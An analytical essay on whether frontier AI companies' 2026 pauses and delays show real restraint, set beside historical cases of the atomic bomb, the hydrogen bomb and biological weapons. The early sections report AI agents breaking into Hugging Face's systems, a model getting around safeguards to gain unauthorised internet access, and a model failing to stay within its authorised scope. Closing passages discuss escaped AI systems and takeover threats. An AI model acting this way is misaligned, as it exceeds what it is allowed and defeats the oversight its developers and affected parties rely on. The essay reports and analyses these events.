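*Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientists' open letter about tools for pacing AI, appeared in July 2026. Most of the scientists gave up little by signing it, and it did not bind any company. But it introduced a phrase to the debate that Amodei adopted two months later.

OpenAI was the first to face real setbacks. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to the same Axios report. In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably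 stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The developers made each of these decisions without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI stopped for weeks when its own systems were misbehaving, although it had every reason to think that others were still building. It did not treat "others will" as reason enough to continue. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

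These pauses are weaker evidence about OpenAI's concern for everyone else. A company that cared only about profit would also stop a model that attacks strangers' computers, since it could face lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop after a visible failure, but not that it would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up AI development, and because the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He also wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

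Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and it was the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Letting evaluators in would not slow Anthropic down much, and the step that would slow it down depended on its rivals.

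Other leaders responded quickly, mostly with statements rather than action. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as supporters of the call. Google DeepMind's support was consistent with what Hassabis had said in January, that he thought he would back a pause if every competitor joined. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg in effect disagreed too, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had held back a model. If that account is right, Zuckerberg accepted a delay despite opposing a general slowdown, while several executives who endorsed a slowdown did not announce one.

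OpenAI matched a rival's promise to let evaluators in, which is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer acting first and another following. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and it doesn't give the other company a chance to pull ahead. A developer could copy it even if it never intends to hold back.

OpenAI's September pause was also the kind of test described earlier, because Anthropic's closest competitor had stopped some of its work. Anthropic did not visibly slow down in response. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

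That is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic was pressing ahead only because others were. It had probably planned those training runs and launches long before, and Amodei had said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. OpenAI had stopped because of its own failures and might have resumed at any time. Anthropic also decided before 26 October to delay its next large training run. That could have been a response to OpenAI, but Amodei has not explained it that way.

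### What governments did

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Companies may find it hard to coordinate without the government's help, so a chief executive who doesn't want an agreement can point to the same obstacle as one who does. We can learn more from what companies do where they need nobody's permission, such as delaying their own models or sharing safety research.

Trump's position is hard to interpret. Around the time he was refusing to slow down, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned regular talks. A government that might accept limits would want such a hotline, but so would one that intends to win and hopes to avoid an accident on the way. The hotline is a small commitment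 that doesn't limit either country's development or let either inspect the other. If the talks turned to inspecting data centres, we would learn much more about what each government would accept.

### What can outsiders see?

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but in September Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this. They are outside specialists who work at the company with roughly an employee's access and check whether it keeps its commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

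Anthropic began working with a team from METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of model design. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

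METR's team of six may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets and full access is expensive and inconvenient.

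An earlier arrangement with METR shows how redactions can limit an outside review. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of evidence that were missing.

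METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. On one set of benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's appeal to slow down, which he made during METR's study. The contrast is a little unfair because most of the year METR measured came before the appeal, so its figures can't show whether Anthropic changed course afterwards.

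Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying they kept other developers from learning how to move faster. He accepted that they also made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, because publishing those methods could speed up the whole race, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason. METR's embedded team formally has broader publishing rights, and its first reports will show how much Anthropic lets it publish in practice.

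METR's access has already exposed one gap between private and public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the confidential version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was more reassuring than the private one, though it wasn't false.

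The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. In November McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to the policy. That report will be a better test of the policy than any of Anthropic's general statements about it, because the company has a commercial reason to find that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

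### 30 November

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced that the company had moved the start for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) from theft and to improve alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the decision did not follow any incident. This distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. The decision also did not depend on any rival doing the same.

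Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

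How much Anthropic gave up depends on whether we count the length of the delay or its effect on capabilities. If Anthropic has a three-month lead over its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. But smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. That would be about 3% of the lead. If Lifland is right, the delay does little for safety and is also a weak signal, because a company with no interest in restraint could have done the same without losing much of its lead.

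The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland still thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown.

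Outsiders can't easily check the delay because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. The training dates in METR's report are consistent with this, since one model finished in September or October, but they don't confirm it. METR's embedded team could probably settle the question by comparing how Anthropic used its chips in November and December with how it had planned to use them.

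OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can monitor what the model does. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they asked other leading developers to make the same promise.

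In 2023, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever defended developing superintelligence despite its risks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes. The new statement goes further because it includes a condition under which OpenAI would not build it at all. As worded, this condition does not depend on what rivals do, so it is hard to reconcile with the clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that allows weaker requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system. If a careless competitor were about to build superintelligence, OpenAI could justify relaxing its requirements under that clause even though the new promise would require it to hold back.

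The proposal has no numerical limit, no date and nobody to enforce it. OpenAI did offer to publish its models' perplexity over time, which rivals can use. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. Publishing it reveals commercially sensitive information and lets others see how fast OpenAI is moving. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Until labs agree on a method, rivals can follow OpenAI's progress but can't reliably compare it with their own.

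OpenAI was probably working on its proposal before Amodei announced the delay, even though the timing makes it look like a reply to Anthropic. Pachocki had already set out much of the idea on 22 November. OpenAI also did not announce a new delay of its own with the proposal.

### Restraint or self-interest?

The argument that Anthropic acted out of self-interest starts with timing. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that investors already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it as a risk in its prospectus on 26 October. Once the shares were trading, the company presented the same fact as leadership on safety. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so we can't say how much the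 essay contributed.

Tech Trenches also lists earlier warnings that appeared close to a product launch or a round of financing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anything Amodei published between 22 September and the end of November would have looked well timed. In that period Anthropic launched models twice, filed its prospectus and listed its shares, and no day was more than 17 days from one of these events.

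The listing also made the claim about the delay more believable, because a company can lose a great deal by making a false statement in a prospectus. Even Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A leader who wanted to be free to slow down later would give investors this warning before they bought shares, but the company's lawyers would advise the same whatever the leader wanted.

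Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to write rules that protect it from competition. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, made the charge in 2025. Amodei's proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so small companies would be exempt. But a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would eventually face the same testing and waiting periods with much less money. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public.

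In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only if the model was likely to kill or badly injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in the near future. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety, whereas Amodei argued in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law. This contrast is the best evidence that the company's private aims differed from its public ones. However, Anthropic promised to revise the wording within days, and its next draft will show whether Amodei's essay reflects a real change.

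On the other hand, Anthropic is asking for a ban on using the newest models for research, which could hurt Anthropic especially. Such a ban hurts a company most if its research relies heavily on those models, and METR found that Anthropic's does. Anthropic would give up less if its rivals relied on their models just as much, because then everyone would slow down together and the leader would stay ahead.

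Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 may be better evidence of restraint than the November delay. The earlier delay was longer, and Amodei described its effect on Anthropic's lead only afterwards, when doing so could help the company's image less. He wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months, though this is his own estimate.

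The 30 November announcement should therefore change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose a reader initially thought Anthropic was equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If a sincere company would certainly have announced these measures, and a self-interested one would have done so 80% of the time, the reader should now think there is about a 56% chance that Anthropic is sincere. An action that would have been ruinous for a self-interested company would be much stronger evidence of sincerity. Anthropic may also have both motives, wanting to make the race safer and to win it.

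Amodei could also say, without spending anything, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Thezvi would like him to answer and suspects he would say no. His answer would help show whether he thinks he is in a stag hunt, where he would rather pause if the others did, or would prefer to build in any case. Only one of his three reasons against stopping is about who else might build.

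One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Anthropic's position is at least consistent. If a company believes AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's, it can ask everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. Another commenter expects Anthropic to keep its word until the last few months before superintelligence, when it would gain the most by breaking it. If so, its good behaviour now is poor evidence of how it will behave then.

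The next test will come in January, when METR's team will be on site. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. If a rival releases a much stronger model in the meantime, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to start on time even if it hasn't finished the security work.

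## What happened when earlier weapon builders doubted their rivals' restraint?

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined the work because they feared a German bomb, but learned before they finished that Germany wasn't building one, a test no AI company has faced yet. Five years later, the American government had to decide, without knowing what Stalin would do, whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Historians now know much more about what the rival was doing in each case than the decision-makers did.

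### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938. HistoryNet reports that Germany began uranium research two years before the United States and that, after an Allied raid, it quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in some reactors.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about the German work and was assuming that equally good physicists with the same facts would make the same choice.

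Compton was right that German physicists understood the possibilities about as well as the Americans did, but wrong about what Germany would choose to do. Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Germans continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

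So Germany held back because of the cost, and American restraint would not have changed its decision. The German physicists didn't think anyone else could build a bomb soon either. British officers were secretly recording ten of them in captivity when news of Hiroshima arrived in August 1945. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes the transcripts, in which Werner Heisenberg suggests that "some dilettante in America" has bluffed the authorities.

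The Allies corrected their mistake slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, partly because its agents could so easily keep track of Heisenberg. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he refused to consider the question settled while anyone still reported that Germany had enough uranium. He faced the same problem as an inspector who has to prove that a secret programme doesn't exist. He also had a reason to leave the question open, since the possibility of a German bomb justified his project.

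Groves had sent a scientific intelligence team called Alsos to follow the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where German physicists had left papers behind. The team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies seized the German laboratories and scientists the following spring.

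### One scientist left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and is the only scientist known to have left the laboratory for this reason.

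Rotblat asked colleagues who had shared his original motive why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work and that they would debate its use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists at Los Alamos had no moral doubts at all and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

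Rotblat's departure could hardly have influenced anyone, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. They had compiled a file of allegations that he planned to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was false, but he still had to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jan Leike, by contrast, could criticise OpenAI publicly when he left.

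Rotblat was in a stag hunt, since he wanted to build the bomb only if Germany was building one. Groves, if Rotblat understood him correctly, was not, because he wanted to build it either way. While the Allies believed Germany was building a bomb, both men could give that as their reason for working on the project. Their motives could be told apart only after the Allies learned that Germany had stopped.

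Some of those who stayed were sincere, though. The war with Japan was still going on, and in July 1945 around seventy scientists signed a petition asking President Truman to limit the bomb's use. They reminded him that they had begun the work for fear of a German attack. But by then the weapon was nearly finished, and they had no say in what happened to it. An AI company whose rivals stopped might also find new reasons to continue, such as the value of the product or the chance that a new rival would appear.

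Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were "surely right" to call for an all-out effort in 1942, given how little they knew, but argue that better intelligence could have made it unnecessary. They also point out that the Soviet Union, which had no serious programme during the war, could not have built a bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets. The project therefore did nothing to stop Germany, the rival its scientists feared, and helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner.

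### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, though nobody yet knew how to make one work. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb fuses light ones, and its designers can make it more powerful just by adding cheap fuel.

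The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort, but they disagreed about whether to make the refusal conditional.

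Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. When others argued that the Soviets might build it anyway, the six replied that an American effort would not deter them, and that if the Soviets used the bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. In game-theoretic terms, they thought the United States was in a harmony game, where refraining was best even if the rival built. They also hoped that the American example would help to limit war.

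Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Their plan needed no inspectors, because a country could not be sure that its design worked without exploding it, and the United States could probably detect the explosion from abroad, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs to retaliate with.

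In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (November 1949), the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission advised Truman by three to two not to develop the hydrogen bomb at that time, although all five believed the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the United States could. Gordon Dean, in the minority, thought renouncing the bomb would give Moscow a potential monopoly. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret talks on arms control first and to build if those failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, noted that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

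Truman made his decision on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, retold it in The New York Review of Books in 1982 from an official's second-hand account. In that account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said in that case there was no choice.

Truman asked what the Soviets were capable of. He did not ask whether they might hold back if the United States did, or how much the United States would lose by waiting to find out. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, which amounted to a conditional offer to stop, with no pause in the meantime.

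### Could the United States have waited?

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviets, who were already trying, could build a hydrogen bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, joined a study in June 1948 of whether such a bomb was feasible. But the Soviets took longer to build one than the usual story of a close race suggests.

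| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | | Tamm's group joins the feasibility study |
| January 1950 | Truman orders the work to continue | |
| November 1952 | First true hydrogen bomb, "Mike", 10 megatons | |
| August 1953 | | Bomb partly powered by fusion, a few hundred kilotons |
| March 1954 | Version that aircraft could carry, 15 megatons | |
| November 1955 | | First true hydrogen bomb, a few megatons |

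The gap between comparable American and Soviet weapons was three years. People who describe the race as close usually count the nine months from Mike to the Soviet test of August 1953, but that Soviet bomb was probably smaller than the largest American fission bomb, which yielded 500 kilotons.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, used these dates to estimate what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Their 1953 test would have warned the Americans, who would have started a crash programme and tested their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes much longer and the United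 States would have had its fission bombs throughout.

York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have had the Mike test to show them that a much better design existed. This is harder to establish, because it depends on whether Soviet physicists had help from American work. They found the crucial design idea about three years after Edward Teller did, and Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* examines whether they found it unaided. York suggested that they might have learned something from Mike's fallout, but Soviet veterans later denied it. If they had no help, American restraint would have delayed them less.

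York thought the chance that restraint would have led to a lasting agreement was much less than even, but that the benefit was worth a small risk. The chance needed to justify restraint depends heavily on the loss from a failed attempt. With the illustrative AI payoffs, a developer that stopped first at a 20% risk needed a 31% chance that its rival would follow. If it could detect the rival's work and catch up, reducing that loss from 0.8 to 0.1, it would need a chance of only about 5%.

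Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not its politics. He thought no president could have survived the public reaction if the United States had held back and the Soviets had tested first. In his view, Truman chose correctly between the options his advisers gave him, and the real failure was that nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's idea into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Bundy slightly overstated the case when he said nobody had presented Truman with other choices. The commissioners' memorandum included both the conditional pledge and the judgment that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. But no official combined them in a proposal, and the secrecy of the debate kept outsiders from doing so.

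### What would Stalin have done?

Sakharov, who became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs, published in 1990, that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from developing the bomb. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in either case.

This is strong evidence that the Soviets would not have followed an American example, though Sakharov was a 28-year-old physicist in January 1950 and had no inside knowledge of Stalin's thinking. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation and did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban. Moscow also had reasons to doubt an American pledge. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, predicted that being first with the weapon would let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet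 Union.

But Sakharov's argument doesn't settle whether the United States should have tried. If York is right, the United States could have offered a test ban, watched Stalin break it and still caught up. Delay might also have let it negotiate with a different Soviet leader. Stalin died four months after Mike exploded, and York thought that Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, and President Eisenhower were both more interested in limiting arms than the leaders before them. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, privately urged the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to seek an agreement before the first test, arguing that it would be too late afterwards, but Acheson would not change the plan.

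### Giving up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and restricted further research to defence, and three months later he extended the decision to toxins. The government then destroyed its stocks and converted part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, to cancer research. American officials had little firm evidence for their suspicion that the Soviet Union also had biological weapons, and their decision did not depend on whether it did.

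These officials had several reasons to refrain from building germ weapons even if the Soviets built them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. And because germ weapons might be cheap to copy, American research could give poorer countries a way to threaten the United States. Oppenheimer's majority had likewise thought it best not to build the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviets did.

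The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspection system. The American government could accept this more easily because it had already decided it didn't need the weapons.

The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, the largest of its kind in history.

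Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that they were keeping up with the Americans. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the American renunciation was a lie until he visited former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991. The American government may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, reported in 2000 that US double agents had falsely told Moscow that the American programme was continuing. It's hard to say how far this influenced the Soviet leaders, who may have wanted the weapons anyway.

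A different American choice probably would not have produced Soviet restraint. If the United States had kept its biological weapons, Moscow would have had a real programme to match instead of an imagined one. Moscow would probably have rejected any demand for inspections, as it had rejected intrusive inspections of nuclear weapons. The Soviet violation did the United States little military harm, but Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If a lead of even a few months mattered in AI, a pause in development could not survive seventeen years of undetected cheating.

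### Where AI differs

The advisers and commissioners in 1949 knew of no peaceful use for a hydrogen bomb, so refusing to build one did not mean giving up profits or medical cures. An AI developer that refrains may give up both. Los Alamos kept going after its first justification disappeared, even though nobody there had a product to sell. A company with investors and customers would probably find it harder to stop.

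The hydrogen bomb also had only two likely builders in 1950, and each was a government that could order its laboratories to stop. AI has several leading companies in at least two countries, which makes it more like biological weapons, which many states could make. Knowledge of how to build either one also spreads easily. An article in Lawfare points out that when the leader in AI speeds up, its rivals often catch up faster. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Nixon's officials worried about teaching potential enemies in this way, but an AI company may need to release its work to earn money from it.

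Fermi and Rabi could rely on an explosion to reveal a breach, but a developer can train and test an AI system inside a data centre without producing any signal that outsiders are sure to notice. The United States could also wait safely because it could already retaliate with atomic bombs, whereas an AI developer might have no such protection if a rival gained a decisive advantage from its system. York's argument that waiting would have done little harm is therefore much weaker for AI, unless inspectors can see the work early and the developer can catch up quickly.

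The largest difference is that an AI system that escaped its developer's control could cause a catastrophe nobody had chosen. A nuclear bomb destroys cities when somebody decides to use it, and the threat of retaliation can discourage that decision. The same threat would not prevent a catastrophe caused by an escaped AI system. This gives developers a reason to fear their own systems. The builders of the hydrogen bomb mostly lacked that reason, although they did worry about radioactivity from bombs that someone had chosen to explode.

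Biological weapons are the closest parallel to this danger. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak ended because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. A leak of smallpox, or of an AI system that could copy itself, could keep spreading. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme for more than a decade.
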